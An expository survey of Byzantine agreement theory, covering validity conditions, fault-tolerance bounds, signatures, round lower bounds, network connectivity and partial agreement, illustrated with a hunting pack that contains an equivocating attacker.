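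**External validity** requires the decision to pass a test that every agent can apply, such as whether a customer has signed a payment. *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) combines this test with weak validity. In the example, X's 40 metres passes the test because the bank is dry there. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) notes this weakness and describes an extension that limits the probability of deciding an attacker's value.

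Cohen and colleagues add that external validity is trivial to satisfy if the agents know in advance a value that passes. For example, a pack that knows 0 metres passes could always meet there. Signatures can prevent this. If the test accepts only a value that at least t + 1 agents have signed as their own input, no attacker can produce a passing value without a benign agent's signature.

External validity suits proposals that a program can check, such as code that must pass a fixed set of tests. For the kind of approval that He and Yu discuss, such a test may take too many resources to run, or nobody may be able to specify it fully. AI agents then judge validity instead, and their shared errors affect that judgment.

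**Requiring a decision within the range of benign inputs** rules out 40 but permits 13, which nobody proposed. Dufay, Ghinea and Paramonov (2026) suggest this requirement in *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication* for combining price reports, sensor readings and updates to a machine-learning model. It makes no sense for a vote between numbered candidates, because candidate 2 is not a compromise between candidates 1 and 3.

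When inputs have several dimensions, the decision must lie in the convex hull of the benign inputs, the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between its points. In d dimensions, tolerating t attackers requires the total number of agents N to exceed (d + 1)t, even with signatures. A hundred-dimensional model update would therefore require more than 101 agents for each attacker. Requiring only that each coordinate lie within the range of the benign inputs for that coordinate avoids this growth, but the decision may then be one that no weighted average of the benign inputs could produce.

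When the only options are attacking and staying out, represented by the values 0 and 1, most of these distinctions disappear because consistency, benign proposal and benign range all permit the same decisions.

### Which conditions a group can satisfy

Civit and colleagues developed a way to test a whole class of conditions at once. They define an *input configuration* as a list of the benign agents in a run together with their inputs. The list contains at least N − t agents. A condition is a function val that assigns to each configuration c a non-empty set of permitted decisions:

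- **Consistency:** val(c) = {x} if every agent in c has input x. Otherwise val(c) contains all values.
- **Weak validity:** val(c) = {x} if c includes all N agents and each has input x. Otherwise val(c) contains all values.
- **Benign proposal:** val(c) is the set of inputs in c.

A condition is *trivial* if some value belongs to val(c) for every c, because the agents could then always choose that value. External validity does not fit this framework, and Civit and colleagues give only an incomplete extension for it.

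Their main result concerns deterministic protocols under *partial synchrony*. Messages may take arbitrarily long up to some moment that the agents don't know, and after it every message arrives within a fixed time. In this model:

- If N ≤ 3t, a group can satisfy only trivial conditions.
- If N > 3t, a group can satisfy a condition exactly when it meets the *similarity condition*.

Two configurations are similar if they share at least one agent and every shared agent has the same input in both. The similarity condition requires a computable rule that takes any configuration of N − t agents and returns a decision permitted in every configuration similar to it. As in the 1985 theorem, a benign agent cannot tell a silent agent from a slow one, so it may have to decide after hearing from only N − t agents. One of these may be an attacker that has behaved well so far, so the benign agent's decision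 must be permitted in every configuration consistent with what it has heard.

The requirement to follow the benign majority fails this test. One configuration lists A, B and C with input 1, and D and E with input 0. Another lists A and B with input 1, and D, E and X with input 0. The two are similar because A, B, D and E have the same inputs in both. But the majority rule permits only 1 in the first and only 0 in the second.

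Consistency passes the test in a pack of six agents with one attacker. Any configuration similar to a given list of five agents' inputs contains at least five of the six agents, so it shares at least four with the list. If that configuration is unanimous for x, at least four of the five listed inputs must be x. At most one value can appear four or more times among five inputs, so the pack can decide that value if there is one, and 0 otherwise.

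The general protocol, Universal, works the same way. The agents first agree on a list of N − t inputs and then apply the rule to it. With signatures, the number of messages grows no faster than N².

In *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) derive a similar test, the containment condition, for synchronous rounds. Constantinescu and colleagues extend both tests to networks where the agents don't know whether delays have a limit, and to protocols that use random choices.

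Choosing a weaker condition saves few messages. The synchronous study proves that even weak validity requires at least t²/32 messages in the worst case, and that the minimum for every other non-trivial condition also grows with t². Both bounds hold even if faulty agents never lie and only fail to send or receive some messages.

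## How many attackers the two conditions can withstand

A group that sends unsigned messages needs at least 3t + 1 members to guarantee both agreement and consistency against t attackers. Four agents can withstand one attacker, but three cannot. Signatures lower the requirement to 2t + 1. Both limits assume synchronous rounds and a direct link between every pair of agents.

Before Pease and colleagues published the first limit in 1980, engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them, because the two working processors outnumbered the faulty one.

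### Why three agents are too few

An informal argument starts from the fact that A and B can't tell who is lying when C sends them conflicting unsigned messages. This doesn't rule out that a cleverer exchange over more rounds would expose the liar. Lamport and colleagues give a version of the argument but warn readers not to trust it, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results.

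Pease and colleagues had already given a rigorous proof that allows any number of rounds. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, use a simpler method. Assume that some protocol lets three agents withstand one attacker. It consists of three programs, A, B and C, each with a link to the other two. Take two copies of each program, give A₀, B₀ and C₀ the observation 0 and A₁, B₁ and C₁ the observation 1, and join all six in a ring:

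A₀ – B₀ – C₀ – A₁ – B₁ – C₁ – (back to A₀)

Each program still has one link to each of the other two kinds. A₁, for example, has a C on one side and a B on the other, just as it would in a group of three. So all six can run as usual, and each ends by choosing an action.

The two conditions do not apply to a ring of six, but they do apply to a hunt of three in which one agent is an attacker. Any two neighbours in the ring receive exactly the messages that the two non-attackers could receive in such a hunt.

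| Neighbours | The hunt of three that looks the same to them | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₀ and C₀ | B and C observe 0, A is the attacker | consistency | C₀ stays out |
| A₁ and B₁ | A and B observe 1, C is the attacker | consistency | A₁ attacks |
| C₀ and A₁ | C observes 0, A observes 1, B is the attacker | agreement | C₀ and A₁ take the same action |

The three results contradict each other, so the assumed protocol cannot exist.

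In each hunt, the attacker has to send the other two the messages they would receive in the ring. In the third hunt, the attacker is B, which sends C whatever B₀ sends C₀ and sends A whatever B₁ sends A₁. To work out these messages, B runs the other four programs in the ring itself (B₁, C₁, A₀ and B₀) and feeds them the messages it gets from A and C.

Random choices don't prevent failure. In any run of the ring, at least one of the three results must fail, so the protocol fails with probability at least 1/3 in at least one of the three hunts.

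### From three agents to larger groups

Lamport and colleagues extend the limit to larger groups by having one agent run several. Suppose a protocol allowed six predators to withstand two attackers. Three agents could then run two predators each, giving both the agent's observation. If one of the three agents is an attacker, at most two of the six predators are attackers, so the protocol still works, and each benign agent can copy the action its predators choose. Three agents would then withstand one attacker, which is impossible. The same argument rules out such a protocol for any group of three or more with N ≤ 3t, because three agents can divide the group into parts of at most t members.

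A pack of six can therefore guarantee success against one attacker but not two. It would need a seventh member for that.

Accepting approximate agreement doesn't lower the limit either. Suppose a commander orders a time of attack, and the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within 10 minutes of each other and, if the commander is loyal, within 10 minutes of the time ordered. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals who could do this despite one traitor could also agree exactly. The commander orders 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who arrives at a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who arrives at 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other for his decision and copies it, or retreats if the other is undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants can't reach opposite decisions from their times alone, because those times would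 have to be at least 40 minutes apart.

### Four agents and one attacker, worked in full

Pease and colleagues also showed that 3t + 1 agents are enough. For three benign agents, A, B and C, and one attacker, X, their procedure takes two rounds:

1. Every agent sends its observation to the other three.
2. Every agent tells the others what it heard in round 1.

Each agent then lists all four observations. It enters its own directly. For each other agent, it enters the majority value of three reports, one from that agent and two relayed by the other two. A missing report counts as 0. The agent attacks if at least three of its four entries are 1.

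Let A, B and C all observe 1. X equivocates in round 1, reporting 1 to A and 0 to B and C. In round 2 it lies again and reverses everything it relays. The benign agents hold these reports:

| Observation of | Reports held by A | Reports held by B | Reports held by C | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | own: 1 | from A: 1, via C: 1, via X: 0 | from A: 1, via B: 1, via X: 0 | 1 |
| B | from B: 1, via C: 1, via X: 0 | own: 1 | from B: 1, via A: 1, via X: 0 | 1 |
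| C | from C: 1, via B: 1, via X: 0 | from C: 1, via A: 1, via X: 0 | own: 1 | 1 |
| X | from X: 1, via B: 0, via C: 0 | from X: 0, via A: 1, via C: 0 | from X: 0, via A: 1, via B: 0 | 0 |

All three lists read 1, 1, 1, 0, so all three agents attack, as consistency requires.

If C instead observes 0 and X behaves as before, only the third row changes. A and B each have two reports that C observed 0 and one from X that C observed 1, so they enter 0. All three lists are then 1, 1, 0, 0, so everyone stays out. If the agents had voted after round 1, A would have counted three 1s and attacked, while B and C would have counted two and stayed out.

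X can still determine which decision a divided group reaches, but it cannot make the members decide differently from one another. If it had reported 1 to both A and B in round 1, the majority in the last row would have been 1, and all three would have attacked.

The procedure works whatever X sends. A benign agent's entry is always right, because the two true reports about it form a majority over X's one. X's own entry may be anything, but A, B and C all record the same one, because they all hold the same three values, the ones X sent to each of them. With only three agents, A would have two reports about C, one direct and one through B, and no majority if they differed.

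The group needs more rounds of relaying to withstand more attackers. When t = 2 and N = 7, the agents use a third round to send reports such as "C told me that B told it that A observed 1". Lamport and colleagues define the general procedure recursively. Every agent passes on what the source told it by running the procedure for t − 1 attackers, then takes the majority of the results.

- If the source is benign, it told everyone the same thing, and benign agents are a majority of those who pass it on.
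- If the source is an attacker, only t − 1 attackers remain among the other N − 1 agents. Since N − 1 is greater than 3(t − 1), the smaller procedure gives all benign agents the same results.

Building the whole list takes 36 reports for four agents, 1,092 for seven and 36,090 for ten. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, gave the first unsigned protocol that avoids this exponential growth in reports. Their protocol lets a source send its value to the group in 4t + 4 rounds, with a number of messages that grows no faster than N⁵. Later work reduced the communication much further. Dufay and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI*, credit Berman, Garay and Perry with the first protocol that tolerates any t below N/3 while sending a number of bits that grows only with N².

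### What signatures change

The ring argument fails if agents sign their messages. In the third hunt, B has to produce messages that A and C would send in other circumstances, and it can't sign them as A or C. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) gives the general rule that the limit applies if the adversary can simulate N + t agents. In the ring, these are the four programs that B runs. If every message requires a lot of computation, as in proof-of-work systems, an adversary with limited computing power can't simulate that many agents, so agreement may be possible even without signatures.

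With signatures, even three agents can build a shared list despite one attacker. If X sends A and B conflicting signed messages in round 1, they discover this by forwarding the messages to each other in round 2, and both enter 0 for X. If A and B both observed 1, both lists read 1, 1, 0, and both agents attack by majority vote.

X might try to avoid exposure by waiting until round 2 and sending a signed 1 to A alone, too late for A to tell B. To prevent this, Dolev and Strong have agents accept a value in round r only if r different agents have signed it, starting with the source. X's late message carries one signature instead of two, so A ignores it. In a larger group, a value that arrives in round t + 1 needs t + 1 signatures, at least one of them from a benign agent, which has already sent the value to everyone else. No benign agent has to forward more than two values from the same source,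 because two are enough to prove equivocation, so the number of messages per source grows only with N².

This method gives all benign agents the same list however many attackers there are, which is why Lamport and colleagues could say that signed messages solve the generals' problem with any number of traitors. But in their problem, one commander sends an order. A group that votes on the shared list also needs consistency, and attackers who outnumber the benign agents can outvote them using only their own signatures.

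No other way of using the list would help, which explains why Cohen and colleagues require at least 2t + 1 agents for consistency. Suppose four predators want to withstand two attackers. A and B report 1 throughout, C and D report 0, and all four otherwise follow the protocol. There are three possibilities:

- C and D are attackers who really observed 1 or simply made up their reports. The benign agents, A and B, both observed 1, so they must attack.
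- A and B are the attackers. C and D both observed 0, so they must stay out.
- All four are benign. A and B see exactly what they saw in the first case, so they attack. C and D see what they saw in the second, so they stay out. The pack breaks agreement without a single attacker in it.

The argument involves no forgery, so signatures make no difference to it. It applies whenever a group can split into two parts of at most t agents each, which means N ≤ 2t. With 2t + 1 agents, the benign ones are a majority, and a vote on the shared list satisfies both conditions. A pack of six can therefore withstand two attackers if it signs its messages.

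A channel that delivers every message to all agents in identical form would also work. Each agent announces its observation once, so everyone gets the same list in a single round. The agents then take a majority vote, which works if N is at least 2t + 1. This approach requires the channel itself to be trustworthy.

Signatures help only if attackers can neither steal keys nor reuse signed messages. If X steals the keys of A and C, it can simulate them again, and the ring argument applies as before. Running several decisions at once with the same keys is also risky, since X can reuse a message signed for one decision in another. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* proves that when two copies of a signed protocol run in parallel with a single common setup, the protocol cannot remain secure if a third or more of the participants are attackers. The serial numbers mentioned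 earlier prevent messages from being reused across decisions.

Signatures also lose their advantage when messages may take arbitrarily long. Suppose A observes 1, C observes 0, and X signs a 1 for A and a 0 for C. Messages between A and C are slow, but A can't wait for C, which might be an attacker that has stopped. A has heard only 1s, so it must attack in case A and X are the two benign agents. C must stay out for the same reason. The signed messages that would expose X arrive after both have acted. Vaidya and Tseng (2026), in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication*, list N > 3t as the requirement when delays have no limit, with or without signatures, even if the agents' results only have to be close to each other.

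Signatures also make proofs longer. To prove that some benign agent observed 1, an agent must show t + 1 signed reports of 1. *Threshold signatures* can compress these reports into one short signature, but Dufay and Wattenhofer point out that creating the keys requires a trusted dealer or a complicated joint procedure. Without threshold signatures, the known protocols that work for every t below N/2 sent a number of bits that grew as N³. Dufay and Wattenhofer reduced this to about N^2.3, using only ordinary signatures.

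### How many rounds it takes

Dolev and Strong proved that a deterministic protocol needs at least t + 1 rounds in the worst case if N is greater than t + 1. This holds even with signatures, and even if the only thing faulty agents do wrong is fail to pass on messages.

The idea is easiest to see with one round and one attacker that may lie. A source S sends its value to A, B and C, who must then decide. If S is benign, they must decide the value it sent. Consider four runs, each differing from the last in a single message:

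1. S sends 1, 1, 1 to A, B and C. S may be benign, so all three decide 1.
2. S sends 0, 1, 1. B received the same message as in run 1, so it decides 1 again, and by agreement A and C do too.
3. S sends 0, 0, 1. C received the same message as in run 2, so all three decide 1.
4. S sends 0, 0, 0. A received the same message as in run 3, so it decides 1. But S may be benign, and then A must decide 0.

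In a longer protocol, an agent that receives a changed message could report the change to the others. The proof rules this out by assuming that this agent is also faulty and stays silent. Each additional round takes one more faulty agent to hide the change, so t faulty agents are enough to defeat any protocol of t rounds. The signed protocol finishes in t + 1 rounds, so t + 1 is the minimum.

The worst case is rare if most groups contain fewer attackers than the protocol allows for. Giannoulea and colleagues cite protocols that stop after min(f + 2, t + 1) rounds, where f is the number of attackers present and t is the number the protocol allows for. A group designed for ten attackers would finish in two rounds if there were none and in five if there were three, instead of the worst-case eleven.

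Giannoulea and colleagues' own protocol also uses predictions about which agents are attackers. These might come from a machine-learning system trained on past behaviour, and they may be wrong or differ from agent to agent. If B is the total number of wrong predictions that benign agents hold, the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1 + min(B/N, f). Accurate predictions therefore reduce the number of rounds, and even very inaccurate ones cannot break agreement or push the number of rounds beyond the order of f + 1. The protocol needs N > 3t however accurate the predictions are.

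Random choices can also reduce the number of rounds, but by how much depends on what the adversary knows and when it must choose its victims. *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* (Efron, 2026) reviews the known results. If the adversary must choose its victims before the protocol starts, the expected number of rounds can grow as slowly as the logarithm of N, for t somewhat below N/3. A constant expected number of rounds can still be possible if the adversary can capture agents during the run but cannot read their private messages. Efron proves that the expected number of rounds is at least of the order of t²/(N log N) against the strongest adversary, which sees every message and coin toss as it happens and uses them to decide which agents to capture. If t is a fixed share of N, this bound grows almost as fast as t, so randomness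 saves few rounds.

### When some pairs cannot talk directly

In a sparse network, agents must pass messages through others, and an attacker along the way can alter them. How many attackers the network can withstand therefore depends partly on its *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects the rest. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agents can agree without signatures exactly when the number of attackers, t, is less than a third of the agents and less than half the connectivity. The connectivity must therefore be at least 2t + 1.

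With that connectivity, a sender can use 2t + 1 routes that share no intermediate agents. Attackers can corrupt at most t of them, so the receiver can trust the majority. If there are only 2t routes, t may carry one value and t another, and the receiver cannot tell which value was sent.

Suppose six predators stand in a circle and each can reach only its two neighbours. Removing two predators that aren't neighbours splits the circle, so its connectivity is 2. A message from one predator to the one opposite can go round either way. If an attacker on one route alters the message, the receiver gets two versions and can't tell which is correct by majority. The pack therefore can't withstand one attacker, although six agents would be enough if each could reach all the others directly. Adding a link between each predator and the one opposite raises the connectivity to 3, which is enough to withstand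 one attacker, and uses 9 links instead of the 15 in a complete network.

The original circle works if messages are signed. The receiver can recognize an altered message and discard it, so one route without attackers is enough, and the required connectivity falls to t + 1. Relaying takes extra time, and Lamport and colleagues show that the benign agents can agree on a signed order in t + d rounds, where d is the largest number of links a message needs to travel between two benign agents through benign agents only.

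Counting routes is not enough when some links work in only one direction, as when one agent can read another's output but cannot reply. Vaidya and Tseng found the exact requirement for signed messages in synchronous rounds. Whichever set of up to t agents is removed, the remaining agents must include exactly one cluster whose members can all reach each other and that receives no messages from the other remaining agents. This cluster must have at least t + 1 members. Every remaining agent can then receive messages from the cluster, directly or through others, and the cluster is too large to consist only of attackers.

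### What the limits do and do not guarantee

If a group meets the limits, a correct protocol exists, but the group benefits only if it follows one. The six predators in the first example had a complete network and only one attacker, well within the limits, and still split because they voted after one round. More agents would not have helped, because one equivocating attacker can split a one-round threshold vote in a group of any size. Language-model groups also fail within the limits in tests.

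Below the limits, every protocol has an attack that defeats it, but most attacks may fail. Three agents that use the two-round exchange are safe if X stops before the exchange starts or tells everyone the same lie, because A and B still end up with the same list. To make A and B disagree, X must tailor its messages to what each has heard, and the observations must be ones that it can exploit. A group of three can therefore survive many attacks in a test without contradicting the theorem, because the test may not have included an attack that works.

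The same applies if more than t attackers join a group designed for t. The guarantee lapses, but the group may still succeed.

The limits also depend on what the group has to achieve. Weak validity permits more attackers when messages are signed. Partial agreement, which Mao and colleagues use for tasks that need only k participants, raises the limit from a third to about half.

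## Mis-coordination, when some agents act and others do not

A group mis-coordinates when some benign agents act and others do not, which violates the agreement condition. If s of the n benign agents act, the classical condition allows only s = 0 or s = n, so every value in between is mis-coordination. Many tasks don't require such strict agreement. For example, if it takes three predators to kill a prey animal, four members of a pack of five can kill it while the fifth rests, but the pack has still failed under the classical definition.

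### Partial agreement

Mao and colleagues relax the conditions for tasks that need only k participants, and call the result the *Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem* (IBGP). Only agents that observed 1 may act, because a predator that can't reach the prey is no help in the hunt. A benign agent that observed 1 is an *active agent* until it withdraws from the common action. With s now counting only the benign agents that observed 1 and act, the two conditions are:

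- **Partial agreement:** either nobody acts or at least k agents act (s = 0 or k ≤ s ≤ n).
- **Consistency:** if all n benign agents observed 1, at least k of them act (s ≥ k).

Mis-coordination then means 0 < s < k. The table shows the possible outcomes for five benign predators and a prey that takes three predators to catch, assuming every predator that joins the hunt can reach the prey.

| Predators that join | Full agreement | Partial agreement |
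|---|---|---|
| 0 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 1 | broken | broken |
| 2 | broken | broken |
| 3 | broken | satisfied |
| 4 | broken | satisfied |
| 5 | satisfied | satisfied |

Partial agreement is more lenient than full agreement about hunts with three or four participants, but stricter about who may act. If only A can reach the prey, full agreement still permits all five predators to charge, while partial agreement permits none to, because s can't get to three. An attacker therefore can't provoke a hunt that too few benign predators can carry out. If three or four can reach the prey, the pack may either hunt with at least three of them or stay out. Consistency requires a hunt only if all five can reach it.

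No protocol can guarantee both conditions unless n is at least k + t. A pack with k = 3 and one attacker, for example, needs four benign members. To see why, suppose catching the prey takes five predators, and A to E report 1 while X reports 0. If X is the attacker, all five benign predators observed 1 and must hunt. But if E is the attacker and X is a benign predator that is out of reach, only four benign predators could hunt, so none of them may hunt. A can't tell the two cases apart, however many rounds of messages the pack exchanges, as long as the attacker follows the protocol apart from its false report.

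### Why partial action can be worse than none

A predator that stays out of the hunt misses a meal, while one that charges alone may be killed by the prey. Mao and colleagues also use two tasks, built on the video game StarCraft II, in which a failed attempt hinders later ones. In one, three exploding creatures must strike an enemy at the same time, or it heals and can no longer be killed. In the other, two fighters must close in together on an enemy that has a long-range weapon. Otherwise it shoots them one after another, and they do too little damage to defeat it.

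Whether an attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely the others are to join. Let b be the gain from success, c the loss from a failed attempt, and p the probability that enough others act. An agent that gets 0 for staying out should act if pb − (1 − p)c is positive, that is, if p exceeds c / (b + c). *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a predator game in which a joint capture by at least two predators earns the team 10 points and a lone attempt loses it 2 or 4. An attempt is worthwhile if p is above 1/6 with the smaller penalty and above 2/7 with the larger one. A false message can do harm by raising an agent's estimate of p. If X tells only A that it will join, A may assume the others will join too, although they are about to withdraw.

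The same problem arises with money in a *threshold public good*, a project that benefits the whole group but only if total contributions reach a minimum. *How insurance affects altruistic provision in threshold public goods games* describes the usual version, in which players don't get their contributions back if the group falls short. Suppose five neighbours can each pay 100 euros towards a well that costs 300. If only two pay, they each lose 100 euros and nobody gets water, so the group is worse off than if nobody had paid.

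*Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) includes a public goods game in which two people each have 56 items to recycle and earn the group benefit only if they recycle at least 84 in total. Neither can reach 84 alone, so any item one recycles is wasted effort if the other does nothing. Public goods also tempt players to let others do the work. Byzantine agreement leaves out this motive because it assumes benign agents follow the protocol even when doing so is a burden.

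Falling just short of the threshold can be the worst result. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) describes an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which six players each had 20 units of money and could invest up to 2 per round for ten rounds. If the group invested at least half of its 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it invested less, they all lost their savings with some probability.

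Suppose that this probability is 90%. The table gives the result for each player when all six invest equally.

| Invested by each player | Group total | Expected amount kept by each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 (20 units with probability 10%) |
| 9 | 54 | 1.1 (11 units with probability 10%) |
| 10 | 60 | 10 |

Players who each invest 9 units end up with about half as much as players who invest nothing. According to Abou Chakra and Traulsen, contributions in the experiment rose when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target.

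Such failures become more common when the group doesn't know how much it needs. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated a population of players in which successful strategies spread. With a high risk and a known target, groups succeeded 95% of the time. Random variation in the target reduced this to 80%, and larger variation reduced it to 50%. Similarly, a pack that misjudges k may hunt with three predators when the prey takes four, and fail.

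Partial action does less harm if others can complete it later. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has ten language-model agents contribute up to 20 tokens each per round to a project that pays nothing until the running total reaches 800. If all ten give the maximum, they reach it in four rounds. If only four do and the rest give nothing, it takes ten rounds, but the early contributions stay in the total. In a hunt, by contrast, A's charge on Monday doesn't reduce the number of predators the pack needs on Tuesday.

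### Missed opportunities

A group misses an opportunity when at least k agents are ready to act and none does. If A, B and C can reach the prey and all stay out, they miss a meal but do not mis-coordinate. Partial agreement allows this, and so does consistency, because D and E observed 0. If all five could reach the prey and stayed out, they would violate consistency but not partial agreement.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines miscoordination more broadly, as the extent to which agents with the same goal fall short of the best result they could have achieved together, so a missed opportunity also counts.

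Mis-coordination also covers agents that all act but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both drivers acted, but they broke full agreement by choosing different sides, with no attacker or false message involved.

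Distinguishing the two failures matters because a designer can often prevent one by accepting more of the other. Agents that never hunt can't mis-coordinate, and agents that learn by trial and error may learn never to hunt. In Zhang and colleagues' predator game, agents trained with a common method called QMIX stopped trying to catch anything and settled for a score of zero. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that a harsher penalty for lone attempts makes agents more inclined to avoid them altogether, at the risk of missing profitable hunts.

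A simpler game from Zhang and colleagues shows why this happens. Two agents each choose among three actions. They earn 8 if both choose the first action, lose 12 if only one does, and get 0 if neither does. Early in training, agents try actions at random, so an agent's partner picks the first action a third of the time. The first action then earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12) / 3, or about −5.3, while each of the others earns (−12 + 0 + 0) / 3, or −4. The action needed for the best joint result therefore looks worst, and as each agent learns to avoid it, the other has even less reason to try it.

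Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a second set of estimates that only move up, towards the best result an action has produced so far. During training, the agents use these estimates to decide what to try, so they attempt the joint action more often. As a result, they learned the best joint action in the simple game and hunted successfully with either penalty. The method depends on practice runs in which failures do little harm, and there was no attacker in the game to exploit the agents' optimistic estimates.

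When several prey are in reach, a pack can also miss one by waiting for another. A predator that commits to a hunt that fails isn't available for other hunts, even if one more participant would have been enough there. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing the most valuable set of prey for a given pack is NP-complete, which means no known method solves large cases efficiently. They suggest going through the prey from most to least valuable and assigning k free predators to each wherever enough are in reach, where k is the largest number any of the prey requires. The prey chosen this way are worth at least 1/k as much as the best possible selection.

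Staying out is not always safe, since fighters come under fire while they wait for one another in the StarCraft task with the long-range enemy. Mao and colleagues nevertheless aim to rule out mis-coordination and treat the average reward as secondary. They point out that the loss is hard to quantify when a failed attempt kills the agent. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) do assign numbers to the outcomes of a game for four language models. A player who hunts a stag receives 10 if all four do so and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts a hare always receives 3.

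### How one attacker splits a single-round vote

Hammond and colleagues expect mis-coordination among agents with a shared goal to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. One agent could announce what it will do and the others could follow, since nobody would have a reason to lie. This fails if the announcer may be an attacker, because an attacker could announce a hunt to one agent and a day of rest to everyone else.

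The one-round vote avoids relying on any one agent, but X can still split it by equivocating. Relaxing the conditions doesn't help, even though the hunt now needs only three of the five benign predators. Mao and colleagues show this for cutoffs of 4 and 5, and the other cutoffs fail as well. In the table, an active predator joins if it counts at least λ reports of 1, including its own, and the others stay out:

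| Cutoff λ | Active predators | What X sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | A joins alone |
| 2 | A | 1 to A | A joins alone |
| 3 | A, B | 1 to A, 0 to the others | A joins alone |
| 4 | A, B, C | 1 to A, 0 to the others | A joins alone |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | 1 to A, 0 to the others | A joins alone |
| 6 | all five | 0 to everyone | nobody joins, which breaks consistency |

The pattern holds for any number n of benign agents, any threshold k of at least 2, and at least one attacker. Suppose some cutoff λ satisfied both conditions.

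1. **λ can't be greater than n.** If all n benign agents observed 1 and the attackers send only 0s, every benign agent counts n. Consistency requires at least k of them to act, so n must reach the cutoff.
2. **λ can't be between 2 and n.** Let exactly λ − 1 benign agents observe 1. One attacker sends a 1 to one of them and a 0 to everyone else, and any other attackers send only 0s. The agent that got the false 1 counts λ and acts. The other active agents count λ − 1 and stay out. One agent acts, which is fewer than k.
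3. **λ can't be 1 or less.** If a single benign agent observes 1, its own report reaches the cutoff and it acts alone.

No cutoff remains. If agents that observed 0 stay out, as they do here, the argument also rules out full agreement whenever there are at least two benign agents.

Only step 2 uses *equivocation*, and even there an attacker can sometimes succeed without it. With a cutoff of 3 and two active predators, X can send a 1 to everyone. Both active predators then count three and join, but two agents are one too few. In general, telling everyone the same lie is enough if the cutoff λ is below k + t, but if λ is from k + t to n, the attackers have to tell different agents different things.

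The vote therefore works if every message reaches all agents in the same form, because all active agents then get the same count and make the same choice. With a cutoff of k + t, at most t of the 1s they count can be false, so at least k agents are active whenever the count reaches the cutoff. If all n benign agents observed 1, the count is at least n, so it reaches the cutoff if n is at least k + t. The pack of five could use a cutoff of 4 and decide in one round, whatever X announced.

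Physical channels sometimes have this property over short distances. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) studies networks in which all of an agent's neighbours receive each of its messages identically. This helps against altered relays as well as equivocation. If B sends a message to C, and C changes it before relaying it to D, B also receives the altered message and can report the change.

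Khan and colleagues prove that when all of an agent's neighbours hear every message it sends, a group can reach full agreement despite t attackers if and only if each agent has at least 2t neighbours and the network's connectivity is at least ⌊3t/2⌋ + 1. For one attacker, both minimums are 2. Six predators standing in a circle can therefore withstand one attacker if both neighbours hear everything each predator says, but not if they exchange unsigned messages in private.

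Without such a channel, changing the way agents count doesn't help. Mao and colleagues assume a shared cutoff for simplicity, but the result extends to every deterministic one-round rule, including rules that give agents different cutoffs or give more weight to some senders. Suppose five of the six predators report 1 and the sixth reports 0. The five may all be benign, so at least three of them must join. Suppose the 1s then change to 0s, one predator at a time. Nobody joins once all the reports are 0, so the pack must switch from a hunt to no hunt when some predator, say E, changes its report. At least three predators joined before that change, and at least one of them, say A, is not E. If E is the attacker, it can report 1 to A and 0 to everyone else. A then sees what it saw before the change and joins, while the others see what they saw after it and stay out.

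Signatures don't prevent this either. E can sign both reports, and the others would need a second round to discover the conflict. An honest report can split a one-round vote in much the same way if it reaches only some members.

A higher cutoff can still make splits rarer. Suppose each of the five predators has an even chance of having the prey within reach, independently of the others. With a cutoff of 4, X can split the pack only if exactly three are active, which happens in 10 of 32 cases, or 31%. With a cutoff of 5, exactly four must be active, which happens in 16% of cases. But the higher cutoff also makes the pack miss more hunts. If X always reports 0, enough predators are ready but the pack stays out in 31% of cases with a cutoff of 4 and in 47% with a cutoff of 5. To reduce the risk of a split without giving up so many hunts, the agents need further rounds, in which those that hear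 too few 1s can withdraw before anyone charges.

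## Why unreliable messages cannot guarantee joint action

Even honest agents can mis-coordinate, with some acting and others staying out, if their messages sometimes fail to arrive. In the *coordinated attack problem*, two generals, A and B, are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They communicate by messengers, who may get lost or be captured. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described the problem under another name in 1975, and the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the generals in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

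In this model, both generals follow the protocol and exchange messages in synchronous rounds. Each message either arrives exactly as sent or does not arrive. The difficulty is that any number of messages may be lost, whereas the Byzantine model assumes that messages between benign agents always arrive.

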